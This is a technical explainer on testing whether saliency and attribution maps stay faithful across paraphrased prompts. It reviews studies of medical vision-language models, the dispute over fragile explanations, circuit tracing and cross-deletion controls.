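An explainer that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly consistent, even if the map were nonsense. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) points out that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity, a measure of how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) concludes that sensitivity shouldn't be the only measure of an explanation. The 2019 paper also shows that reducing sensitivity in the right way can make explanations more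 faithful, so low sensitivity is a reasonable goal as long as something else rules out uninformative explanations.

The same problem arises when researchers train a model to produce consistent maps. He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Visual Grounding through Self-Consistent Explanations*, wanted a model that could locate a "frisbee" in a photograph to do equally well when someone called it a "disc". Their method, SelfEQ, starts from ALBEF, a model that judges whether a text matches a picture, and makes Grad-CAM maps for a phrase and its paraphrase. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce, and part of the SelfEQ loss is the average squared difference between the two maps:

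L_sim = (1/N) Σ (Gᵢ − G′ᵢ)²

Here N is the number of positions in each map, and Gᵢ and G′ᵢ are the scores at position i. He and colleagues warn that training on this loss alone can easily produce maps that are uniform or have tiny values. For example, dividing every score in both maps by 10 divides the loss by 100 but doesn't change the correlation between the maps.

They therefore added a second term, which selects the positions where the two scores add up to at least 0.8, on the assumption that these are probably correct. Within that region, it penalises variation in each map and any average score below 0.4. The table shows how often the highest point of the map fell on the right object in two sets of photographs.

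| Training | Flickr30k | ReferIt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original ALBEF | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| Similarity term only | 68.3% | 56.0% |
| Added term only | 80.9% | 66.6% |
| Both terms | 81.9% | 67.4% |

Training only for similar maps made the maps worse at finding objects than they had been before any extra training. Training with both terms improved them, but most of the gain came from the added term, and the similarity term contributed about one percentage point on each set.

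The added term doesn't rule out every trivial solution. A map that scores 0.4 at every position, for every phrase, would bring both terms to zero. The accuracy figures show that this didn't happen, probably because He and colleagues also continued ALBEF's ordinary training on matching texts to pictures. Once a model has been trained for consistency, high consistency isn't independent evidence that its maps are good. Testing with an explainer other than Grad-CAM would be more informative, because the loss acted only on Grad-CAM maps.

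Training for consistent answers can fail in the same way. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained a medical model only for consistency, it answered "Yes" to every question and was no more accurate than chance. When they added a term that rewarded correct answers, the flip rate still fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and accuracy dropped only slightly, from 84.2% to 82.3%. But rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that the model gets them from the image.

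### Consistent answers that don't depend on the image

For their *PSF-Med* benchmark, Sadanandan and Behzadan took 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present and replaced the chest X-rays with plain grey images and, in a separate test, with X-rays of other patients.

| Model | Answer flip rate across paraphrases | Same answer on a grey image | Different answer on another patient's X-ray |
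| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B was the most consistent model, and its answers depended least on the X-ray. The pattern isn't perfect, since CheXagent changed its answers most often when the prompt was reworded but kept its answer on a grey image more often than MedGemma-4B did.

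Even a perfect model would often give two patients the same answer, so the last column needs to be compared with the rate for a perfect model. If a share q of patients have the finding, a perfect model changes its answer in 2q(1 − q) of random swaps. That is 50% if half of the patients have it and 18% if one in ten does. The 19.6% for MedGemma-27B is therefore a bad sign for common findings but quite normal for rare ones.

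Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, combine the two tests for each question. A question is consistent if the answer stays the same for every paraphrase, and image-reliant if the answer changes when they remove the image. They label a question "Dangerous" if it is consistent but not image-reliant. They test the original MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, as well as versions fine-tuned for consistency.

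The last column below is a calculation from their counts. It shows how many of the consistent answers stayed the same without the image.

| Model | Dataset | Answer flip rate | Dangerous, share of all questions | Dangerous, share of consistent questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma-4B | MIMIC-CXR | 42.9% | 25.5% | 45% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers tuned | MIMIC-CXR | 20.4% | 58.2% | 73% |
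| MedGemma-4B, all layers tuned | MIMIC-CXR | 4.1% | 78.6% | 82% |
| LLaVA-Rad | MIMIC-CXR | 30.8% | 65.4% | 94% |
| LLaVA-Rad, tuned | MIMIC-CXR | 21.8% | 56.4% | 72% |
| MedGemma-4B | PadChest | 81.7% | 9.1% | 49% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers tuned | PadChest | 43.6% | 53.8% | 95% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers tuned | PadChest | 23.8% | 60.7% | 80% |
| LLaVA-Rad | PadChest | 1.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
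| LLaVA-Rad, tuned | PadChest | 25.4% | 44.7% | 60% |

On PadChest, LLaVA-Rad almost never changed its answer when the question was reworded, and all 721 of its consistent answers stayed the same without the X-ray. Its low flip rate and 82.6% accuracy would both look good to a hospital, but it was that accurate because "yes" was the correct answer to 81% of the questions.

Sadanandan and Behzadan report a correlation of −0.89 between the flip rate and the Dangerous share across the ten rows. Part of this is arithmetic, because only a consistent question can be Dangerous, so the Dangerous share can't exceed 100% minus the flip rate. If we instead use the share of consistent questions that are Dangerous, the correlation weakens to about −0.57. This is still some sign that the more consistent models relied less on the image, but ten results from two model families are not much evidence.

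A model can become more consistent without using the image less. In *PSF-Med*, switching off an internal feature that responded to the phrasing of the question lowered MedGemma-4B's flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%. The share of answers that stayed the same when a grey image replaced the original also fell slightly, from 66.4% to 63.1%.

A model may use the image even if removing it doesn't change the answer. Removing the image changed LLaVA-Rad's probabilities on most PadChest questions, but not enough to change the answer. A saliency map of the margin could explain that smaller effect. But if the map's scores are rescaled to add up to 1, it would look the same whether the image moved the margin by 5 or by 0.05, so anyone who sees only the map may assume that the highlighted region decided the answer.

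### Comparing attention with measured importance

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether attention maps show which parts of an X-ray affect the answer. They divided each X-ray into a 16 by 16 grid, covered one patch at a time with grey, and recorded how far the margin fell. This took 256 runs per question and produced a map of measured importance. They then computed the Spearman correlation between this map and the attention map.

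The first results column uses the signed change in margin, so a patch ranks low if covering it makes the model more confident. The second uses only the size of the change. The last column comes from a second dataset, VinDr-CXR.

| Model | PadChest, signed change | PadChest, size of change | VinDr-CXR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | −0.263 | +0.061 |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers tuned | −0.050 | −0.202 | +0.061 |
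| MedGemma-4B, all layers tuned | −0.168 | −0.253 | +0.053 |

On PadChest, patches that received more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less. The correlation was lowest, at −0.168, for the version with all layers tuned, which Sadanandan and Behzadan identify as the one that flips its answers least. Its high consistency didn't make its attention maps a better guide to what affected the answer.

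When measured by the size of the change, the fully tuned version did about as well as the original, so it would be going too far to say that consistency made the tuned models worse. The version with five layers tuned also had a lower flip rate on PadChest in the final *PSF-Med* results, 7.5% compared with 10.3%. Because the correlations on VinDr-CXR are slightly positive, the safest conclusion is that attention has very little relation to measured importance in these models, rather than an inverse one.

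LLaVA-Rad had a positive correlation, +0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Covering patches of the image barely changed its output, so its attention was weakly correlated with very small effects. A tester who looked only at the correlation would rank it above all three versions of MedGemma.

Other explainers did no better. Integrated gradients had correlations between −0.21 and −0.28 with the size of the change in margin. RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and is unrelated to Sengupta and colleagues' explainer of the same name, had correlations close to zero.

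Occlusion has its own weaknesses as a standard. An enlarged heart covers many patches, so hiding one of them may have little effect even if the model relies on the heart. The model would also never see a grey square on a real X-ray. The researchers tried other fills and never found a positive correlation on PadChest, so the grey fill alone doesn't explain the result. Testing larger patches would have been useful too.

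### Controls for ignored inputs

A tester can detect most of these problems by changing something that should matter. With images, the tester can repeat the test with a blank picture and with a picture of something else. *PSF-Med* used a grey image, while the main test in *Consistent but Dangerous* left the image out of the prompt. Leaving it out avoids showing the model a strange picture, but leaves no patches to score. A blank picture keeps the patches, so the tester can compare maps as well as answers. For a question about a document, the tester can remove the document or replace it with an unrelated one, since the model may already know the answer from its training.

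For occlusion maps, the swapped picture is a better choice than a grey one. Covering part of a grey picture with the same grey changes nothing, so every score would be zero and the correlation would be undefined.

Another control sets the baseline for similarity by keeping the picture and asking about a different part of it. For a photograph of a red bus and a cyclist in a yellow jacket, "What colour is the jacket?" would be a good control for "What colour is the bus?", since the answer should also differ. This comparison is worth checking item by item. If the map for the jacket question is as close to the original question's map as the paraphrase's map is, that item provides no evidence of consistency.

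The table shows invented results for two models that have the same consistency score.

| Comparison | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between maps for two wordings of the bus question | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correlation between maps for the bus and jacket questions | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Correlation between maps for the real photograph and a blank one | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Same answer on a blank picture | 15% | 90% |

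Model 2's maps stay much the same for every question and picture, so its correlation of 0.90 is almost no evidence of how it treats paraphrases. If model 2 had kept its answer only 15% of the time when the picture was replaced with a blank one, the explainer would be the more likely cause of the similar maps, because the model would clearly be using the image and the maps would not show it.

A third control compares the maps with evidence that people have marked. The share of the score inside the marked area means little by itself, since a large area will contain a lot of the score by chance. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore compared each radiologist's box with boxes in other places in *Attention Without Grounding*. The original MedGemma-4B's most-attended patches had an overlap score of 0.037 with the correct box, 0.042 with a slightly shifted box, and 0.052 with a box far away, so the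 attention was no better than chance at finding the abnormality.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also ran the comparison on image classifiers trained for chest X-rays, to check that the test could detect a good map. The result is less clear than they suggest. On a third dataset, which has detailed outlines instead of boxes, the highest point of one classifier's map fell inside the outline 37.5% of the time, 12.5 percentage points more than for shuffled maps. For maps that combined attention with gradients, from the MedGemma version with five layers tuned, the figure was 39.7%, a gain of 17.1 points. Some of the MedGemma maps therefore did contain information about where the abnormality was.

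An accurate map can also miss the marked area, if the model relied on something the radiologist considered irrelevant. Covering the marked area and measuring the effect on the answer avoids this problem and doesn't require a saliency map. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this for a newer version of CheXagent, and also covered a random area of the same size for comparison. On VinDr-CXR, covering the radiologist's box lowered the margin by 0.57 more than covering the random area. On PadChest the difference was 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero. The same model can evidently use the right part of the image on one dataset and show no sign of doing so on another, so the controls have to use the same images and questions as the consistency test.

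## Finding out whether the model, the explainer or the wording caused a difference

Suppose a model gives the same answer to two wordings of a question, but the saliency maps differ. The model may have used different evidence for the second wording, the explainer may have failed, or the second wording may have asked for something slightly different. In 2021, two groups of researchers looked at the same kind of experiment and disagreed about which of these caused the difference.

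### The dispute over fragile explanations

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests whether an explainer's map of word importance can be changed without changing the predicted label. The researchers' program replaces words with close synonyms, starting with the words that matter most to the prediction, and keeps the version whose map differs most from the original. They tested integrated gradients and LIME on classifiers of film reviews and news articles. With fewer than 10% of the words replaced, the Spearman correlation between the original and new maps fell by over 20%, and they concluded that both explainers are fragile.

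Their conclusion depends on a chain of premises:

- The original and reworded texts mean the same thing.
- The model gives both texts the same label.
- A model that gives the same label to two texts with the same meaning has reasoned in the same way.
- A faithful explainer gives similar maps when the reasoning is the same.
- The maps are very different, so the explainer is not faithful.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a model can give two texts the same label without reasoning about them in the same way. They point out that with only two labels, a model that reasoned at random would still give both texts the same label half the time. Classifiers also sometimes change their label after edits that people consider trivial, so their reasoning can evidently differ a lot between similar texts. When the reasoning differs, a faithful attribution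 map should differ too, but a test like the one by Sinha and colleagues would count that difference as a failure of the explainer.

Ju and colleagues showed this with a model in two parts. An extractor selects 20% of the words in a sentence, and a classifier decides from those words alone, so we know which words reached the classifier. The researchers replaced words with synonyms, kept the label the same, and searched for versions in which the extractor selected different words. Even when synonyms counted as the same word, the old and new selections had no word in common in 31.8% of cases with 10% of the words replaced, and in 50.5% with 20% replaced.

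The experiment shows that one model can give the same label to similar texts for different reasons. It is weaker evidence about how often ordinary models do this, because the researchers searched for the worst case and the extractor had to discard four out of five words, whereas an ordinary model can use them all. The extractor also processes the whole sentence before selecting words, so the discarded words can still influence the label.

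Sinha and colleagues' results contain evidence for both sides. The table shows correlations for integrated gradients on short film reviews with fewer than 10% of their words replaced.

| Model | Correlation, most damaging replacement | Correlation, random replacement | Average confidence, no words replaced | Average confidence, four words replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
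| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| BERT, adversarially trained | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

A randomly chosen synonym lowered the correlation to about 0.8 for two of the models, so a deliberate search was not needed to produce much of the drop. DistilBERT's reasoning probably did change in some cases. In one example, three replacements turned "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label stayed negative, but the model's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to even odds.

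RoBERTa's results are harder to explain this way, because its average confidence stayed at 0.98 while its maps changed just as much. Excluding low-confidence predictions, as Ju and colleagues suggest, would have removed few of these cases. But a model can stay confident while relying on different evidence, so RoBERTa's maps could still have been faithful.

Sinha and colleagues also tried to find out whether the model or the explainer caused the instability, by including a BERT model trained to resist misleading edits. Its maps were the least stable of the three, which they took as a sign that the explainers are fragile even on robust models. But such training rewards a model for keeping the same label, even if its reasoning changes. They also report no results for an ordinary BERT model, so we can't tell whether the training made the maps more or less stable.

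It is also doubtful that all the texts kept their meaning. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, rose from 131 for the original film reviews to about 286 for the versions selected for DistilBERT. Some of these sentences were probably too odd for a careful reader to accept as paraphrases.

*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) doesn't settle the matter either. It describes both positions and cites the same 2018 work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola in support of each. There may be no general answer, since the cause can differ from one pair of prompts to the next. An explanation that changes with a synonym is a problem for someone reading the map whether the explainer or the model caused the change, but the remedy differs. A faulty explainer can be replaced, while a model that relies on different evidence after the rewording may need retraining or closer supervision.

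### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can sometimes check whether a model's reasoning changed by tracing its circuit, the set of internal connections the model relies on most. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found a circuit using 600 prompts from one variant of a task, then tested whether it also explained the model's behaviour on another variant. For some pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other, which is good evidence that the model used different mechanisms.

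The median overlap between two circuits' connections was 0.45 when neither circuit worked on the other variant and 0.54 when both did. With so small a difference, a similarity score alone would have been a poor guide to whether the mechanism had changed.

Part of a mechanism can also change while the rest stays the same. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studied sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", which a model should complete with "Anna". Swapping the order of the first two names does not change the correct answer. One attention head received almost the same signals for both orders, but another, which helps produce the final name, received completely different ones.

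*Query Circuits* (2025) compared circuits of up to 500 connections for paraphrases of a single prompt, and found 66 connections that appeared in every circuit. The paper interprets these as a shared core. They make up only 13% of the 500 allowed, but this is one example, and the shared part tends to shrink as more circuits are compared.

How much a prompt changes seems to matter too. As described earlier, rewording an instruction changed a model's circuit no more than using different data did. But when *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* also renamed the labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:", the overlap between circuits fell by a further 10 to 25 percentage points, in the worst case to about the level found between different tasks. So the assumption that the reasoning stays the same is reasonable for some paraphrases and wrong for others.

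Tracing circuits takes a lot of work and requires access to the model's internals. A simpler test uses the same idea of transfer but needs only the model's output probabilities.

### Testing each map under both wordings

A cross-deletion test checks whether the evidence highlighted for one wording also matters for the other. The tester deletes the units that each map ranks highest, under both wordings, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls.

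Suppose a twelve-sentence document describes a bus journey. The two wordings are "Was the bus late?" and "Did the bus arrive late?", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 for both. The map for the first wording ranks sentences 2 and 3 highest, and the map for the second ranks sentences 7 and 8 highest. The table shows the probability of "yes" after each deletion in three invented cases.

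| Sentences deleted | Case A, wording 1 | Case A, wording 2 | Case B, wording 1 | Case B, wording 2 | Case C, wording 1 | Case C, wording 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 and 3 (map 1) | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 7 and 8 (map 2) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Two random sentences | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

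In case A, deleting either map's top sentences cuts the probability to about 0.42 under both wordings. This can happen if the model needs two facts, for example a scheduled time in sentences 2 and 3 and an arrival time in sentences 7 and 8. Each map ranks a different half of the evidence highest, but both halves matter under both wordings. The difference between the maps therefore hardly matters here, even if their correlation is low.

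In case B, each map identifies sentences that matter only under its own wording. Removing sentences 2 and 3 lowers the model's confidence in its answer under the first wording but not the second, and the reverse is true of sentences 7 and 8. The model relied on different evidence for each wording and both maps showed this correctly, so changing the explainer wouldn't help.

In case C, deleting the top sentences has no more effect than deleting random ones. Either the explainer highlighted the wrong sentences or the document contains the same evidence twice, and we need a further test to tell which.

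If pᵢ(−Tⱼ) is the probability under wording i after deleting the top units of map j, the average advantage of a map under its own wording is

G = ½ × [p₁(−T₂) − p₁(−T₁) + p₂(−T₁) − p₂(−T₂)]

G is 0.01 in case A, 0.435 in case B and 0 in case C, so interpreting a value near zero also requires knowing the size of the drops. G is also close to zero if map 1's top sentences cut the probability under both wordings and map 2's do so under neither, even though the explainer has failed on the second wording.

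If the two maps share some of their top units, deleting only the units they don't share is better, because deleting the shared ones lowers the probability whichever map they come from. If the model's starting confidence differs between wordings, the margin between "yes" and "no" is a better measure than the probability, which may barely change if it starts close to 1. With many items, the tester can average G over them and compute a confidence interval by resampling whole items.

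### Repeated evidence and damaged prompts

Repeated evidence can make good maps look bad in a deletion test. Suppose sentence 2 and sentence 7 both state that the bus was twenty minutes late. Deleting either one leaves the other, so the probability may fall only from 0.90 to 0.88, as in case C. But if deleting both lowers it to 0.35, the two sentences clearly matter together. Any deletion test with a result like case C should therefore include a run that deletes the top units of both maps at once.

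Another useful test, known as sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted units and deletes everything else. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the usual formula as s(x) − s(x^R), where s(x) is the score of the original answer and s(x^R) is that answer's score when only the highlighted text R remains. A small difference means that the highlighted text is enough for the answer. In the example, keeping only sentence 2 might give a probability of 0.86, and keeping only sentence 7 might give the same.

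Evidence can be sufficient for a prediction even if the model didn't use it. For example, a sentence that states the answer will produce that answer when the model sees it alone, even if the model ignored it in the full document. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which compares explanations across languages, warns that if evidence is sufficient but removing it changes little, the model could have reached its prediction from other cues.

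The cross-deletion test can also miss case B, a real change of evidence, when the input contains redundant evidence. The model may use sentence 2 under the first wording but switch to sentence 7 when sentence 2 is deleted. Deleting sentence 2 would then barely change the answer.

Deletion also creates prompts that the model would rarely receive. Removing "driver" and "bus" from "The driver cleaned the bus" leaves "The cleaned the", which might lower the probability just because the sentence no longer makes sense. Deleting whole sentences disrupts the text less than deleting words. The random deletions in the table are a partial control if they remove a similar amount and kind of text.

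Ju and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that a deletion test is itself a kind of explainer and favours explainers that resemble it. They compared three explainers on a BERT film-review classifier. Leave-one-out, which scores a word by deleting it, did best when they tested the explainers by deleting words. When they instead replaced words with plausible alternatives, a method that makes such replacements did best. The remaining explainer did best under a third kind of modification, designed to suit it.

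This objection is serious when comparing explainers, but it matters less for cross-deletion, where one explainer produces both maps and the same deletions apply to both wordings. If that explainer is occlusion, though, deleting the top unit will lower the answer's probability under the wording that produced the map almost by definition, so the informative result is the effect under the other wording. Repeating the test with a different way of removing text would show whether the result depends on the removal method.

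An alternative to deleting whole units is to mask part of each one. *Noiser* (2025) criticises full deletion for treating all the selected tokens as equally important. Its measure randomly masks parts of each token's internal representation in proportion to the token's score. This uses the whole map and avoids choosing how many units to delete. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and a partly masked token may be just as unlike the model's training data as a missing one.

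### Changing one factor at a time

Cross-deletion applies to a single pair of maps. To find the usual cause of low consistency, the tester can change the wording, the explainer and the model separately, and rerun the identical prompt to measure noise. A grid of five wordings, two explainers and three models is often enough to see a pattern.

| Pattern in the grid | Likely cause | What to do next |
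| --- | --- | --- |
| One wording gives a different map for every model and explainer | The wording changed the meaning | Have someone read it again |
| One explainer's maps change for every model, while the other's stay the same | The explainer | Compare with its rerun noise |
| One model's maps change with every explainer | The model | Run the cross-deletion test |
| The maps change for one combination only | That model and explainer together | Report the combination |

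The wording is the easiest cause to overlook, because the tester has already approved it. If "What colour is the bus painted?" moves the highest score away from an advertisement on the side of the bus in all three models, the new wording probably changed the question's meaning, so it does not belong with the other paraphrases. This evidence is weaker if the models come from the same family, since they may share a mistake.

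Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that both the model and the explainer affected how stable explanations of image classifiers were. Explanation maps were more stable for classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes than for ordinary ones. But many explainers were also very sensitive to their own settings, and sometimes a new random seed alone changed the map. The explanations' average accuracy over a dataset did not reveal this sensitivity.

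In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) suggest dividing the change in the attribution map by the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output. If the map changes a lot while the representation hardly changes, the explainer is a more likely cause. A large change in the representation is harder to interpret, because representations can change in ways that don't affect the answer. The measures are also designed for tiny changes to an input, and a paraphrase is a large change.

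### The same models ranked by different explainers

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that a stability result from one explainer does not support a general conclusion about the model. As an example, they took three image networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's explanation maps from two points in its training. Their results therefore concern stability during training, not under rewording.

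They used only the 2,430 X-rays (72% of the test set) that all three networks classified correctly at both points. To compare two maps, they marked the areas in each that scored above 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, then measured the overlap with the Jaccard index. They did this with two explainers related to Grad-CAM. The table also shows the Pearson correlation between the same maps.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Pearson, LayerCAM | Pearson, Grad-CAM++ |
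| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Only the top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last with both explainers, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal.

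The correlations give a much stronger reason for caution, because they rank ResNet50V2 first with both explainers, although it has the lowest overlap with both. InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 again swap places between explainers, but in the opposite direction. So the choice of similarity measure affects the ranking at least as much as the choice of explainer, possibly because two maps with large marked areas overlap a lot by chance, while correlation depends on the pattern of scores inside and outside those areas.

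Elangovan and Ting want researchers to report results from at least two explainers with different mathematical foundations, or else limit their claims to the one they used. This is sensible for paraphrase tests too. Their two explainers are both gradient methods for convolutional networks, so comparing integrated gradients with occlusion, for example, would be a stronger check. If two explainers rank the models' consistency differently, averaging their scores would hide the difference. It is better to report both scores and use cross-deletion to see which maps identify evidence that matters.

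### Comparing models with one explainer

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Workday changed the model and kept the explainer fixed. They compared two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text at once and classify it, with four decoders from the Llama and Qwen families, which predict the next token and are the usual basis for chatbots.

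They edited film reviews and news texts in six ways: swapping neighbouring characters, deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, and translating the text into German and back. The explainer ranked words by occluding them one at a time. In 64,800 cases, they checked whether the top-ranked word had changed.

| | Encoders | Decoders |
| --- | --- | --- |
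| Top-word flip rate, all edits | 0.470 | 0.125 |
| After deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| After shuffling words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| After synonyms or back-translation | 0.027 to 0.030 | 0.021 to 0.022 |

Zhang and colleagues still found a gap between encoders and decoders when they kept only the cases where the label didn't change. The flip rates were 0.471 for BERT and 0.465 for RoBERTa, compared with 0.075 to 0.133 for the decoders. Changed labels therefore don't explain the overall result.

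The last row of the table is the relevant one for a paraphrase test, and the models hardly differ there. The large overall gap comes from typing errors, missing words and shuffled words. Most of these edits are not paraphrases, though they matter for a company that processes messy text.

The rates in that row may also be low partly because the text changed so little. The researchers replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the words with synonyms, rounding down, so an 18-word review had zero, one or three words replaced. Back-translation can also return a sentence unchanged. The paper doesn't report how much of the text each edit changed, so a rate of 0.03 could mean that the explanations were very stable or that many of the pairs were nearly identical.

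The definition of the top word creates another problem. The paper's formula identifies the top word by its position, so deleting an earlier word counts as a flip even if the top word stays the same. Suppose the same word always stays on top unless it is deleted, and is equally likely to be anywhere in a text of n words. Deleting m words at random then produces a flip with probability

1 − (1 − m/n) / (m + 1)

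For a text of 40 words, this is 0.68 after two deletions, 0.82 after four and 0.91 after eight, which correspond to the study's three levels. The average is 0.80, close to the encoders' rate of 0.834. So if the software followed the formula, nearly all of the encoders' flips after word deletion could come from counting positions. Shuffling also moves words, but only near the shuffled places, so position probably explains less of the flip rate after shuffling. Counting positions favors synonyms, because a replacement has the same position as the original word and doesn't count as a flip.

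Under the same formula, the decoders' rate of 0.198 is surprisingly low, perhaps because their top word was often near the beginning of the text. The rule for ties could produce this. If a model is so confident that removing any single word leaves its probability unchanged, every word scores zero, and the rule selects the leftmost word both before and after the edit. The model would then look very stable even though its map contains no information. Zhang and colleagues mention that confident models might appear stable, but keeping only the cases with an unchanged label doesn't test for this.

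Alternatively, the software may have compared the words themselves. Deleting the top word would then count as a flip, and random deletions would remove it in about 12% of cases. That would account for more than half of the decoders' rate, but most of the encoders' rate would still reflect real changes in the explanations. This reading fits the synonym results less well, because replacing the top word would also count as a flip and should have produced a rate well above 0.03. Neither reading easily explains all the figures.

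RoBERTa's labels were unchanged in 100.0% of cases on all three datasets, even though some edits deleted a fifth of the characters or words. A classifier that gives nearly every text the same label would also score 100%, and its word scores might be mostly noise. The paper reports how often the labels stayed the same but not how often they were correct, so we can't rule this out.

Even if the measurements are sound, they don't show that decoders are inherently more stable, because the decoders are also much larger. They have 7 to 70 billion parameters, while the encoders have 110 to 125 million. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't separate the effect of model type from that of size. Size may account for part of the gap, since the largest decoder had a lower flip rate (0.083) than the smallest two (about 0.15).

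They also tried LIME on 180 BERT cases and got a flip rate of 0.744, compared with 0.589 for occlusion. They conclude that the instability comes from the encoder rather than the explainer. But LIME adds its own sampling noise, and without LIME results for a decoder, we don't know whether the gap between encoders and decoders would remain with LIME.

A tester comparing models this way should match the words before checking for flips, count deleted top words separately, and report how often several words tie for first place. The report should also include the models' accuracy and the share of words that each edit changed.

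### When several words carry the same evidence

Some instability may be unavoidable when inputs overlap. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a higher importance than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model trained in the same way.
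- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other for every pair, with no ties.

The proof assumes that some trained models rely more on j and others more on k. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model, including those that rely more on k. But a faithful ranking must put k above j for those models, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once.

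Caraker and colleagues also give conditions under which retraining produces both kinds of model. If two features carry the same information and the training method treats them alike, chance determines which one a model uses more. In a breast tumour dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers trained 50 models with different random seeds, the order of the two features flipped at a rate of 48%.

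"Stable" here means stable across retrained models, whereas a paraphrase test keeps the same model and changes the prompt. The simple part of the proof still applies to paraphrases. If a model relies more on word j under one wording and more on word k under another, no single ranking of the two words can be faithful to both. But the theorem doesn't show that rewording changes which word a model relies on more, because its argument about chance applies to training, and a finished model doesn't change between prompts.

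*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) studies attribution maps meant to tell people what they could change to get a better decision. It proves that for some models, no explainer can provide such maps and also guarantee that they change only slightly when the input changes slightly. This result applies to particular models and to arbitrarily small changes, so it doesn't prove that maps must differ between paraphrases.

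In an experiment on text, Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on film reviews with five random seeds and compared how much attention neighbouring words received. The ranking by attention was unstable for 14.5% of the pairs, including "not" and "bad", which had a flip rate of 40%. With only five models, that rate depends on one or two of them. The researchers describe the experiment as suggestive rather than as an extension of their theorem, because attention weights don't have the properties their mathematical model assumes.

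They solve this by allowing ties, or by reporting one total for a group of features that carry the same information. This is also useful for paraphrases. For example, sentences 2 and 7 of the invented bus document both state that the bus was late.

| Unit | "Was the bus late?" | "Did the bus arrive late?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence 2 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Sentence 7 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Both together | 0.60 | 0.60 |
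| All other sentences | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The highest-scoring sentence changes, but the total for the repeated fact doesn't. Naming sentence 2 as the reason for the answer would therefore be misleading, while giving 0.60 to the statement that the bus was late would be correct for both wordings. The individual scores still matter if someone needs to know which sentence the model used, for example because one comes from an unreliable source.

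The words "not" and "bad" need to be grouped for a different reason than words that repeat each other. Neither word means "not bad" on its own, so an explainer that scores them separately has to divide the phrase's effect between them. Scoring the phrase as one unit avoids this.

The tester should choose the groups before seeing the maps, since almost any two maps will agree if the groups are large enough. A good way to check a group is to delete each member separately and then all of them together. Sentences 2 and 7 belong in one group if, under both wordings, removing either one alone barely changes the answer but removing both clearly changes it.
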